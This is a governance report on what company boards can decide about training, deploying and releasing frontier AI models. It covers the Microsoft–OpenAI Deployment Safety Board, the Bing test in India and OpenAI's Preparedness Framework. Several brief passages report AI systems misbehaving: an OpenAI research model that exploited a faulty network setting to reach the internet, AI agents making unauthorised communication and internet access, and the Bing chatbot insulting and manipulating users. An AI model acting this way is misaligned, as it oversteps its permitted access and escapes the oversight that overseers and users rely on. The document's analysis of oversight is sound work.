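# What boards can decide about training, deploying and releasing frontier AI models

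## What kinds of say can a board have over an AI model?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Executives usually decide whether to continue at several points in developing each model. They answer to a board of directors, a small group that is legally in charge of the company. Since 2021, a few companies have written down what the board, or a body close to it, may do about a particular model. OpenAI has given such powers to its board and the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), and Anthropic to its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) in 2021 to review models before release.

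The wording of these arrangements can hide large differences in how much power a board has. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, executives approve or reject recommendations about safeguards and the SSC "provides oversight" of their decisions. Oversight could mean that directors must approve a decision before it takes effect, or that they get a report a week later.

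### From training run to released weights

A company's earliest decision is whether to start a training run. Training begins with pre-training, a long and expensive phase in which the model learns from an enormous body of data. In December 2026 Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had moved pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January so that it could improve its safeguards first. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that no safety incident had prompted the change, and he called the six-week delay substantial in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American companies. A board that steps in before a run starts does so while there is no model to misuse or steal, but it also has no model to test, so it knows very little about what it is stopping.

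Once a run is under way, somebody has to decide whether to continue it. After pre-training, developers train a model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for answers and actions that succeed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company may have been thinking of an incident on 20 September, when one of its research models, still in training, exploited a faulty network setting and gained limited access to the internet. According to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

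Internal deployment comes next, when the developer's own staff and systems start using the model for practical work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each advance. The public sees nothing at the internal stage, but the risk has already gone up. ITHome noted that OpenAI's staff can give an internally deployed model access to Slack, the company's code and its infrastructure.

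Release means making the model available to people outside the developer, and it comes in degrees. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines deployment decisions to include standalone models, applications and services, and lists the variety of possible release strategies among the things that make these decisions hard. In a limited release, the developer picks who gets access. In a general release, anyone can sign up, but the model still runs on machines the developer controls. The developer can go further and publish the weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own hardware.

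Mistral, a French developer, did several of these things with one model. It opened a preview of Mistral Large 4 through its own interface on 6 October 2026 and promised the weights by the end of the month, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. It put them on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, on 29 October. It also offers a specialised variant to selected partners, such as the security company Orange Cyberdefense.

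Publishing a model's weights differs from every earlier step because the developer loses control of the model. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reported that OpenAI's systems for serving models to customers already include a way to take a deployment down. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that the developer of an open-weight model often cannot monitor how people use it, and that people who have the weights can remove its safeguards, frequently with very little computing power.

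A board's power over "release" may not cover earlier decisions, such as whether to continue developing a model. Some developers set separate conditions for halting development and deployment. G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, commits in its safety policy to restrict deployment of a model if it cannot reach the required safeguards against misuse, and to pause further development if it cannot reach the required level of security. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces both clauses. The security clause has to apply earlier because thieves can steal a model's weights even if the company has never released them.

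### Directors and executives

Most large American companies, including Anthropic, are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law is the natural place to look for a board's basic authority. Under section 141(a), in the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the board manages the company's business or directs the people who do, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. Stockholders elect directors and can usually remove them, but they do not run the company. Every US state has an equivalent rule, according to the law-school text in Open Casebook.

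In practice, directors meet occasionally and officers run the company day to day. The board normally chooses the chief executive, and it can replace that person or overrule any manager. Judges mostly don't intervene in board decisions. *The Delaware Way*, the state's own account of its law, describes deference to directors who act loyally and carefully. That deference covers a careful decision to release a model as much as one to hold it back.

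A board acts by voting, and the number of votes it needs matters when time is short. Under the default rules, five directors make a quorum on a board of nine, and a majority of those present decides, so three votes can be enough. The directors may meet by telephone, but to act without a meeting, all nine must consent in writing. A chief executive who sits on the board, as many do, can therefore prevent it from acting without a meeting by not signing.

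A Delaware board can also give a committee nearly all its powers over the business, including decisions about AI models. The exceptions are a short list of matters such as changing the bylaws. A committee of four needs three members for a quorum, and two of those three can act for the committee, unless the company has set higher numbers. Only directors can sit on such a committee, so a staff group like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which reviews evidence about risk and makes recommendations, does not hold the board's power in this way.

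Directors depend on executives for most of what they know. Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees. This is sensible, since part-time directors can't be expected to rerun safety tests, but it also means the law will usually protect a director who accepts a mistaken assurance about a model. Directors have a separate duty to monitor the company, though it is hard to breach.

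Some AI companies, including Anthropic, have altered this standard arrangement by incorporating as public benefit corporations. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* defines these as for-profit companies whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. In a conventional Delaware corporation, directors may consider other people's interests only to the extent that doing so advances the stockholders' financial interests, as Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC* (2026) explains. A public benefit corporation's board therefore has a stronger legal basis for turning down a profitable release. It isn't obliged to turn one down, though, because directors meet their balancing duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and within the bounds of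 ordinary good sense.

A nonprofit parent is a charity that controls a business. OpenAI's is the OpenAI Foundation, and the SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described his new post in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) as a seat on the "nonprofit board" that includes serving on that committee. A trust such as Anthropic's LTBT influences the company by electing some of its directors. A joint body created by contract, such as the DSB, has only the authority that the two companies agreed to give it.

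### Five rights

What a board or committee may do about a model usually comes down to one or more of five rights.

A plan subject to an approval right can't proceed until the board says yes, while a plan subject to a veto right proceeds unless the board says no beforehand. The two rights give nearly the same power to an alert, well-informed and united board, but they lead to different results when the board is late or split. For example, if eight directors split four to four on releasing a model, there is no majority, so the board has not acted. The model is then released under a veto right but not under an approval right.

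Engineers face the same choice when they design safety systems. Raj explained that OpenAI's Control Room, a service that tracks research jobs running on the company's models and can stop them, is "fail-closed", meaning that if the service breaks down, the company's systems deny every request for model output. If a board doesn't act, an approval right similarly blocks the decision, while a veto right is "fail-open" and lets it go ahead.

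A delay right lets the body hold a release until a stated concern is met. The strength of this right depends largely on who judges whether the concern has been met. If the body judges, it can delay the release indefinitely, which is close to a veto. If the executives judge, the delay may be very short. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI gave its Safety and Security Committee, "along with the full board", authority to delay a release "until safety concerns are addressed". That sentence does not specify who decides whether the concerns have been addressed.

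A reversal right lets the body undo a decision that management has already taken. The body can use it as soon as the executives decide, which may be days or weeks before anything reaches a customer, so a reversal need not mean pulling a product off the market. A notification right only requires someone to tell the body about the decision. It gives the body no power over the decision itself, but it does give it a chance to use any other powers it has.

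Approval and veto rights also differ in who has to make the case. Executives who need the board's approval have a strong reason to bring it evidence, because the board can wait until they do. Under a veto right, directors must find a reason to object in time, so executives can benefit from giving them little information.

| Right | When it applies | If the body stays silent | Information it needs | What it can achieve once a model is out |
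|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Before the step | The plan stops | Enough to justify a yes, which executives have reason to supply | Nothing for that release, though a missing approval is proof of a breach |
| Veto | Between notice and the step | The plan goes ahead | Early notice, and enough evidence to form an objection | Nothing for that release |
| Delay | Before the step, until someone judges the concern met | The plan goes ahead | Early notice, and a concern specific enough to state | Nothing for that release, though it may hold the next, wider one |
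| Reversal | From management's decision onwards | The decision stands | Knowledge of the decision, and evidence of a problem | Withdrawal of a hosted model, but no recall of published weights |
| Notification | Whenever the rule sets, before or after the step | Nothing changes | None, since the right itself supplies the information | Knowledge, which the body may use under its other powers |

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on control over frontier AI, offers a way to judge powers like these. It argues that people control a system only if they can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene "while intervention can still alter the outcome", which requires authority, information, independence and time. The paper is an argument rather than a study of boards, and it says that none of the theory behind it proves its proposals would work.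 Its emphasis on time is still useful, because a list of formal powers doesn't show whether a board has time to use them.

### An invented release, day by day

Suppose a company has a board of seven. On day 0 its executives decide to release a new model. On day 3 the model opens to the public on the company's own servers. On day 7 the directors learn of the release from a routine report. They also learn of an unresolved test result, in which testers, with some persistence, got the model to help with a cyberattack that its safeguards should have blocked. The directors can meet on day 8.

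If the board holds an approval right, the model should not have been released on day 3, because the board had not approved it. The board's silence until day 7 would have meant that the executives had no permission to release it, and the earliest proper release date is the day the board votes in favour after seeing the test result. The executives broke a rule by releasing the model, and the breach is easy to prove because there is no approval on file. The right did not physically stop them, but it means they cannot claim they thought the release was allowed.

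The effect of a veto right depends on whether the executives had to give notice. If the rules require five days' notice before a release, the executives broke them both by sending no notice and by releasing the model before day 5. If the rules give the board a veto but don't require notice, the executives complied with them, and the board's right ran out on day 3, four days before any director knew there was something to object to.

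A right to delay is no more useful on day 7, because no release is pending. The board might still delay a later step, such as a version with fewer restrictions for business customers, until someone fixes the cyberattack problem, but the model already released would stay available.

Under a reversal right, the board meets on day 8 and orders the model offline. The company runs the servers, so it can quickly comply and end new use. But the public has had the model for five days, and the order can't undo anything people did with it in that time, including any attack the model helped with.

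A notification right has been satisfied by day 7 because the directors have been told, provided that the rule set no earlier deadline. If they want the model withdrawn, they must rely on their general authority over the company.

In this example, when the board finds out matters as much as which right it has. If the board instead learns of the decision on day 1 and meets on day 2, the veto and the delay both work. The reversal right works too, because the directors can undo the executives' decision before any customer has used the model. Even a right only to be notified gives them a day to press the chief executive.

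Seven days is not a pessimistic assumption, either. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that engineers at OpenAI saw some unauthorised communication and internet access by the company's AI agents in May 2026 but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. Those engineers had full access, and a board hears later than they do, usually in summary.

If the company in the same example publishes the model's weights on day 3 instead of opening a service, an approval right protects exactly as much as before, and so does a veto or delay right that the board uses in time. A right to reverse the decision protects much less. On day 8 the board can order the company to remove the file from its own page and stop supporting the model, which will slow down people who have not yet downloaded it. But those who downloaded it between day 3 and day 8 keep their copies, can pass them on, and can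 remove the safeguard that the board was worried about. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue more generally that control over irreversible decisions exists only if somebody can prevent or constrain them before their consequences set in.

A company can soften this by releasing in steps. Mistral published its model's weights 23 days after opening a preview, which gave it time to watch how people used the model. A board with a veto over the weights could have used it during those 23 days. But Mistral had publicly promised the weights when it opened the preview, and a board that stops a promised release has to explain itself to customers as well as executives. A board that wants a real choice about weights is better off being asked before the announcement.

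### General authority and written rights

Someone could fairly object that all of this is unnecessary. If a Delaware board directs the whole business of the company, it can already approve, forbid, postpone or undo any release. The directors in the example need no special right to meet on day 8, vote four to three, and instruct the chief executive to take the model down.

That is correct as law, but the general power comes with no procedure. Nobody has to tell the directors about a particular model beforehand, send them the test results, or hold the release for their approval. The executives' decision stands until the directors act, so in practice the general power resembles a reversal right without a guarantee of notice. To use it, directors have to learn of the problem some other way, call a meeting, and win a majority, perhaps against a chief executive who sits on the board and has supplied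 most of the evidence.

A written right with a procedure settles these matters before anyone is angry or in a hurry. A good procedure specifies which decisions it covers, who must bring them to the body, how early and with what evidence, what vote is needed, and what happens if no vote takes place. It also makes asking awkward questions a routine part of a director's job, whereas calling an emergency meeting amounts to accusing the chief executive of something. Rosenbacke and colleagues use the example of a rocket launch, where the launch team asks every station in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket, so nobody has to volunteer the first objection or win an argument.

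Writing a power down does not guarantee that anyone will use it. Swiss regulators had broad legal powers over Credit Suisse and used many of them, but Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the regulators never used the strongest ones before the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues would treat a power to stop something as unproven until someone has used or tested it.

The written text also matters more when a committee holds the right than when the full board does. If a company policy says the board may "delay" a release, the full board still has its wider authority to forbid it, unless the charter removes that authority. Under section 141(c), a committee has the board's powers only to the extent that the board's resolution or the bylaws provide. If the resolution covers only delay, a committee that wants to cancel a release has to persuade the full board.

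A trust or a joint contractual body starts with even less power, because neither is the board and section 141(a) gives them none. Partners in a joint body can rely only on the contract and on each other's willingness to honour it. Trustees who elect directors can change who votes, but they cannot order a model offline themselves unless some document gives them a say over models. Replacing directors is likely to take longer than the three days between decision and release in the example.

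## What was the Microsoft–OpenAI Deployment Safety Board, and was it bypassed?

The Deployment Safety Board (DSB) was never a board of directors, only a panel that Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to set up.

Microsoft very probably bypassed the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) at least once. In 2022 the company tested a version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, on Bing users in India. Microsoft denied this in 2024 but has since reportedly conceded that the model was GPT-4. Two accusations against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, are harder to judge. He allegedly told OpenAI's directors that the DSB had approved features it had not, and told his chief technology officer that a new model could skip the DSB's review.

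### The review on paper

Microsoft and OpenAI have worked together since 2019, and by early 2023 Microsoft had put billions of dollars into OpenAI (Fortune, 2023). OpenAI built its frontier models on Microsoft's supercomputers, and Microsoft sold access to those models and put them into its own products. A new model could therefore reach the public when OpenAI opened it to its own customers or when Microsoft added it to a product like Bing. A safety review that covered only OpenAI's launches would have missed Microsoft's.

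Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), dated 26 October, describes the joint review. The British government had asked for details of the company's safety policies before the summit, and Microsoft replied with a long account of its practices, including a few paragraphs on the DSB.

Microsoft and OpenAI had "together defined capability thresholds", and a model that reached one would go to the DSB for review before its first release or "downstream deployment". Microsoft didn't define "downstream deployment", but it most naturally means using a model inside someone's product. Models below the thresholds could presumably go out without DSB review. Microsoft didn't list the thresholds alongside this description, so readers can't tell which models should have gone to the DSB.

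Staff then prepared "detailed artefacts", Microsoft's term for files recording how the two companies had identified, measured and reduced a model's risks. They drew on Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, its internal rulebook, and on OpenAI's experience of releasing models. Where the companies thought it appropriate, the files also covered external evaluations and adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The review also included "model capability discovery", which means finding out what a model can do.

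After the DSB's review, Microsoft ran its own safety review of the model as part of a finished product, because filters and usage limits can make a product safer than the bare model. Microsoft's Responsible AI Council, co-chaired by its president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, dealt with difficult questions across the company. The council is easy to confuse with the DSB, but it was part of Microsoft's own governance.

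Microsoft wrote that the DSB's processes dated from 2021, "well ahead of regulation or external commitments", and that the two companies had used them on several frontier models, including GPT-4. It offered little evidence for this, giving no date for any review and mentioning no case in which the DSB had rejected a model or sent it back for more work.

### Who sat on it, and did anyone have to obey it?

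In that description, Microsoft didn't name the DSB's members or say how many seats it had, how the companies divided them, or what vote a decision required. It referred to "our teams" preparing the files, which suggests that employees of both companies were involved, but it didn't identify who received the files.

The missing voting rule matters more for a joint panel than it would for most committees. If each company held half the seats, a disagreement between them would end in a tie, and the outcome would depend on whether a deployment needed the DSB's approval or the DSB could only veto it. Outsiders can't tell what the DSB's rules required when the companies disagreed, which is when it had the most to contribute.

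Microsoft described the DSB's work in that passage as "review" and did not say that the DSB had to approve anything. A review can end in permission, or in advice that executives are free to ignore. Other evidence points towards permission. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, said in 2024 that an earlier version of the board had reviewed and approved the company's first GPT-4 release. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, has testified to a dispute about whether OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip the board, which suggests that its review was not optional.

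So people at both companies seem to have treated the DSB's approval as necessary, but that doesn't establish that it was legally binding. The lawyers might have been interpreting a contract between the companies or, just as plausibly, an OpenAI policy that OpenAI could change at any time. Microsoft did not identify the contract behind the DSB, and without its terms nobody can say what either company owed the other for skipping a review.

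Even a binding approval right would have been awkward to enforce because Microsoft ran Bing itself. To keep a model out of Bing, OpenAI would have had to withhold it beforehand or afterwards confront the company that supplied its money and computers. Microsoft did not describe any higher body to which either company could appeal.

### The Bing test in India

Microsoft was testing chatbots in India before GPT-4. In February 2023 the company said it had begun testing chat features there in late 2020, on "earlier models". Semafor covered the statement at the time and pointed out that Microsoft had not initially disclosed the tests or what it had learned from them.

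Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* described public testing of a chatbot called "Sidney" in November 2022, when some users were already complaining about it. One user wrote on Microsoft's support forum that the bot was misbehaving. When the user threatened to report it, the bot replied that nobody would listen and that the user was "irrelevant and doomed".

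Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited group of users on 7 February 2023. Within about ten days, the chatbot had told New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he was not happily married. Microsoft then limited conversations to five turns. OpenAI had warned Microsoft about putting an early version of its model into Bing, specifically about "inaccurate or bizarre" responses, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*.

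In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, told the New York Times, in a report republished by the NZ Herald, that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022. He said some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4, and others had told him that Microsoft did not get approval from the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) first. According to Kokotajlo, the board learned of the tests through reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

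Shaw denied this, saying that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Microsoft had first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, and a predecessor to the safety board had reviewed and approved it.

At that point the evidence did not strongly favour either side. Kokotajlo gave his name and had been prepared to lose equity worth about $1.7 million rather than sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, but he was repeating what others had told him. Shaw was speaking for the company that ran the tests, which should have known what they contained. In 2024, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* was reasonably sceptical, noting that this was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article and that Microsoft denied it.

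Later reporting has supported Kokotajlo's account. In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, including memos by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist. According to a summary by the Indian outlet Madhyamam, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), they found that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 through Bing in India in 2022, against OpenAI's advice and without the joint board's clearance. Madhyamam also reported that, after the investigation was published, Microsoft confirmed it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India.

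Madhyamam was summarising another outlet's work, so the date of that confirmation is less certain than its content. Microsoft conceded which model it had used, but Madhyamam did not report any concession that the company had needed the DSB's approval or had failed to get it. Even so, the confirmation undermines most of Shaw's 2024 answer, which was that the Indian tests involved no OpenAI model and that the first GPT-4 release came in early 2023, with approval. If GPT-4 was in the Indian test, the approval he cited was for a later release.

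Microsoft could still argue that the DSB did not exist yet, since Shaw's reference to a predecessor implies that the review body was something else even in early 2023. Yet Microsoft had told the British government that it set up the DSB's processes in 2021 and had used them on GPT-4. Both statements can be true if the companies began a joint review in 2021 and later reorganised the panel that carried it out. In that case, Microsoft would have skipped the predecessor's review rather than the DSB's, which makes little practical difference.

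Microsoft could also argue that a limited test is not a release, but the test involved members of the public, and Microsoft's own description covered downstream deployment as well as first release. The capability thresholds give Microsoft a better argument. It wrote in October 2023 that the two companies had defined them, but did not say when. If they did so only after the Indian test, there may have been no written trigger for a review in 2022, whatever OpenAI's staff thought should happen.

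It is less clear what people at OpenAI knew. Madhyamam reported that Microsoft did not disclose the test to OpenAI's leadership at the time, but also that OpenAI had advised against it. OpenAI's staff may have objected to a proposal and never heard that Microsoft had gone ahead, or managers may have known when the directors didn't. Tasha McCauley, then a director, learned of the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Windows Central, summarising an earlier report on Altman's dismissal, likewise said that he was at the meeting and did not mention the test. His silence looks worse if he knew about the test, and the sources that criticise it generally assume that he did. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said the incident had been "kind of completely ignored".

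The informality is worrying because OpenAI's directors were relying on the DSB as a safeguard. McCauley found out about the skipped review because someone chose to mention it. In Microsoft's description of the DSB, OpenAI's directors had no role in the process and no right to be told when one of the companies had skipped it.

The DSB's own conduct afterwards doesn't look much better. Kokotajlo's claim that it let the wider rollout proceed is compatible with Shaw's claim that a review body approved the early 2023 release, because the panel could have learned of the Indian test, looked at the product and approved it anyway. It may have reviewed the product seriously, since Microsoft described extensive testing of the model with OpenAI before Bing's limited preview, followed by numerous rounds of testing on the application itself. Still, there had been complaints since November and a reported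 warning from OpenAI, and the public version went wrong in much the same way. Kokotajlo also complained more broadly that OpenAI's safety protocols, including the DSB, rarely seemed to slow anything down. OpenAI's spokesperson replied in general terms that the company was proud of its safety record.

### Three GPT-4 features

In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint safety board had approved three contentious GPT-4 features, according to a March 2025 report by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter and Altman biographer. Helen Toner, another director, asked for the documents and reportedly found that the safety board had approved only one.

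A journalist's reconstruction is weaker evidence than the documents themselves, and the gap could have an innocent explanation. Altman might have been repeating what a subordinate told him, or describing approvals he expected within days. Deliberately misleading the directors would also have been risky, because they could check his claim against the documents. But directors use statements like this to decide whether to worry, and the law protects good-faith reliance on executives, so Toner had no obvious legal need to ask for the documents. If she hadn't asked, the directors might have gone on believing that Microsoft and OpenAI had jointly approved all three features.

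The story also counts somewhat in the DSB's favour. DSB approval is a specific event that should leave a record, so a part-time director without technical staff could check a claim that the DSB had approved the features. Many safety assurances are too vague to disprove, and Toner could hardly have disproved a claim that OpenAI had tested the features thoroughly.

Toner had doubts about the reviews behind such a record too. In a video deposition shown to the jury at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, she described the safety board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge. This is sworn evidence that the early reviews were fairly rough but improved. Toner also called the making of AI models "more like alchemy than chemistry", which Lopatto took to mean that nobody has a clear-cut way to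 test them for safety.

### The lawyers and GPT-4 Turbo

The best-supported accusation concerns GPT-4 Turbo, an update to GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. Hagey reported the outline in 2025 and named the model. Murati then described what appears to be the same dispute under oath, in a video deposition that the jury saw in May 2026.

Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, reported Murati's testimony that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no". Ratnam (2026), in *Sam Altman vs Elon Musk*, added that Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, and found that his account didn't match Altman's. Neither article names the model, so the link to GPT-4 Turbo rests on Hagey's account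 and how closely it matches the testimony.

Murati heard directly what Altman and Kwon each told her, but she apparently did not hear what the two men said to each other. Executives often misunderstand lawyers, and Altman might have heard a conditional answer from Kwon as a yes. Windows Central reported in its summary that OpenAI's lead counsel had "refuted the allegations", without making clear which ones. That may be a garbled version of Kwon's denial that he had cleared the model, in which case it supports Murati.

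Her motives are mixed. She now runs Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that has hired many people from OpenAI. But she supported Altman's reinstatement after the directors dismissed him in November 2023, and Financial Express' *‘My concern with Sam was…’* reported that she told the court the directors had caused "complete and utter chaos". She also said her issues with him were "very much around management". She seems to have regarded the incident as one more case of Altman telling different people different things, and that restraint makes her easier to believe.

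The trial did not resolve whether Altman had misled Murati. Tabios (2026) reported the verdict on 19 May in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Musk's case was about OpenAI's shift away from its original structure, so the jury could reject it either way.

There is a plausible argument that GPT-4 Turbo didn't need a review. Microsoft wrote that capability thresholds triggered the DSB's work, and the DSB had already reviewed GPT-4. If an updated model crosses no new threshold, a second full review might add little. A company that ships updates every few months would reasonably want a rule that doesn't require a full review for each one.

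The problem is who applies the rule. An executive who can declare a model exempt can keep the DSB from meeting at all, which is easier than overruling its refusal. OpenAI's lawyers would be a better choice than Altman, but the decision would still belong to only one of the two companies the DSB was meant to bring together. It would be safer to send every doubtful case to the DSB and let it decide whether a review is necessary. Microsoft's opinion on GPT-4 Turbo would have been useful here, but Lopatto noticed that its lawyers mainly used their turns at the trial to have witnesses confirm that Microsoft had not been present for the events in question.

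Neither Dupré nor Ratnam reported what happened after Murati spoke to Kwon. OpenAI may have sent the model to the DSB as a result, in which case the process worked because she checked. The testimony supports a claim that Altman wrongly told her a review was unnecessary, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 Turbo was released without one.

### Does the DSB still exist?

The accounts of the DSB's work mostly cover 2021 to 2023. Microsoft wrote in October 2023 that it expected the process "to evolve over time". In his June 2024 reply to Kokotajlo, Shaw defended the review of GPT-4 and gave no sign that the companies had closed the board. OpenAI had just announced its own Safety and Security Committee, which could provide oversight independent of Microsoft.

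Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated their partnership in October 2025 and again in 2026. Evidence about Bing in 2022 or GPT-4 Turbo in 2023 cannot show whether the new agreements kept, narrowed or dropped the joint review. The companies still have a reason to review models jointly as long as Microsoft puts OpenAI's models into its own products, but joint review is easier to abandon now that each company has its own safety framework. The current contract would settle the question, as would a statement from either company naming the last model the DSB reviewed.

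## What may OpenAI's board do under the Preparedness Framework?

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides whether to release a model. The full board may reverse that decision, and the board and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) share the power to delay a release. OpenAI's published rules don't require the board to approve a release beforehand, and they set no deadline for executives to tell the SSC about one.

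OpenAI publicly set out its board's powers in the Preparedness Framework and several related announcements, though these documents aren't entirely consistent. The terms of the Deployment Safety Board, by contrast, were never public.

### The beta of December 2023

The first version of the Preparedness Framework let OpenAI's board review leadership's decisions and demand reports. "Where necessary", the board could also "reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action". OpenAI (2023) issued this version as a beta on 18 December, a month after Sam Altman's dismissal and return. By default, "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the CEO or a person the CEO designated, made the final decision on everything the framework covered. A Preparedness team tested models and reported to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), whose chair sent each case to leadership with a draft of possible next steps.

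The power to require a revised course of action is broader than the power to reverse a decision. The board could require more testing, a smaller group of customers, or no release at all. Because it can reverse any decision, the board can also overrule a chief executive who has refused to release a model.

The beta also set fixed limits. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk score was "medium" or lower with safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if the score was "high" or lower. A director without technical training could compare a score with these limits. Judging whether the score was right was much harder, but the board could ask for an independent audit of the tests.

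### A committee that may delay

The board did not form the SSC until May 2024. According to OpenAI (2024), the committee could at first only make recommendations to the full board. Bret Taylor chaired it, and the other members were Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. As chief executive, Altman was therefore helping to advise the board on safety decisions that the framework left to him.

This arrangement lasted about four months. After a 90-day review, the committee recommended that it become an independent oversight committee, and OpenAI adopted the recommendation in September 2024. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general. Altman and Taylor were not on the new committee.

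The same announcement promised that company leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. It also gave the committee, "along with the full board", the power to delay a release. This could mean that the committee and the board each hold the power, in which case the committee could delay a release by itself, or that they must act together. On the second reading, the committee gains almost nothing, because the full board could already order a different course of action under the beta framework.

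The first reading seems slightly more natural to me as ordinary English, but lawyers could argue for either, and the board's resolution would settle it. The announcement also didn't define "major" or promise that the briefing would come before the launch, when a delay is still possible.

OpenAI made one stronger promise in September 2024, when it said it would build an integrated safety and security framework with clear criteria for launching models, and that the SSC would approve it. This is a true approval right, but it covers the rules for releases, not the releases themselves.

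### Version 2, step by step

The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework gives the fullest account of how OpenAI is supposed to decide. OpenAI applies it to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a dangerous capability level that existing safeguards don't address. This includes every frontier model it plans to release, powerful agents that only its staff will use, and big changes to how an existing model is deployed, such as publishing its weights.

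Under Version 2, the SAG decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear, which should prevent disputes like the one Mira Murati described over the Deployment Safety Board. But if the SAG decides that a model isn't covered, the directors may have no report or formal decision to review.

OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold when it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that could help a novice create a known biological weapon would reach this threshold. The Critical threshold is for models that create an unprecedented kind of threat.

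Staff first run automated evaluations on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, so that the results come close to what a determined attacker could get out of it. They put the results in a Capabilities Report for the SAG. The SAG can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as laboratory studies or testing by outside experts.

If a model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the risk that remains. The SAG can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose changes. Under Version 2, the group's recommendations should be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which puts it under some pressure to avoid recommending outright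 against deployment.

Every recommendation goes to leadership, which still means the CEO or a delegate. Leadership makes "all final decisions", including whether to deploy and whether to accept any remaining risk. It can also decide without the SAG, which OpenAI said "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

The filibuster rule lets a chief executive launch a model before the SAG has finished its work, since OpenAI did not limit the rule to emergencies or to decisions that reduce risk. There is a reasonable case for the rule, because a staff committee shouldn't be able to paralyse a company by failing to meet, and an executive may need to withdraw a model in the middle of the night.

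Leadership also appoints the SAG's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decisions for the group. A chief executive can therefore reject a recommendation and later decline to reappoint the people who made it, though I wouldn't assume that anyone at OpenAI has done this. The SAG's independence depends on the chief executive's goodwill, and only the directors can overrule the chief executive in this procedure.

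Directors have a role only at the end of the decision procedure. The board's Safety and Security Committee "will be given visibility into processes", can review decisions, and can require reports from leadership. The board may reverse a decision or mandate another course, a power worded almost as it was in 2023. The framework doesn't require the committee or the board to act before a launch. The CEO can therefore launch a model on the same day that the Safety Advisory Group advises against releasing it, and still follow the decision procedure.

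The CEO might still have broken the framework's main commitment, which is that a model rated High must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI deploys it. But the CEO also decides whether the safeguards meet that standard. The framework no longer has the beta version's fixed limit on risk scores, so a director who wants to object has to dispute the CEO's judgement.

### Who knows and who can act

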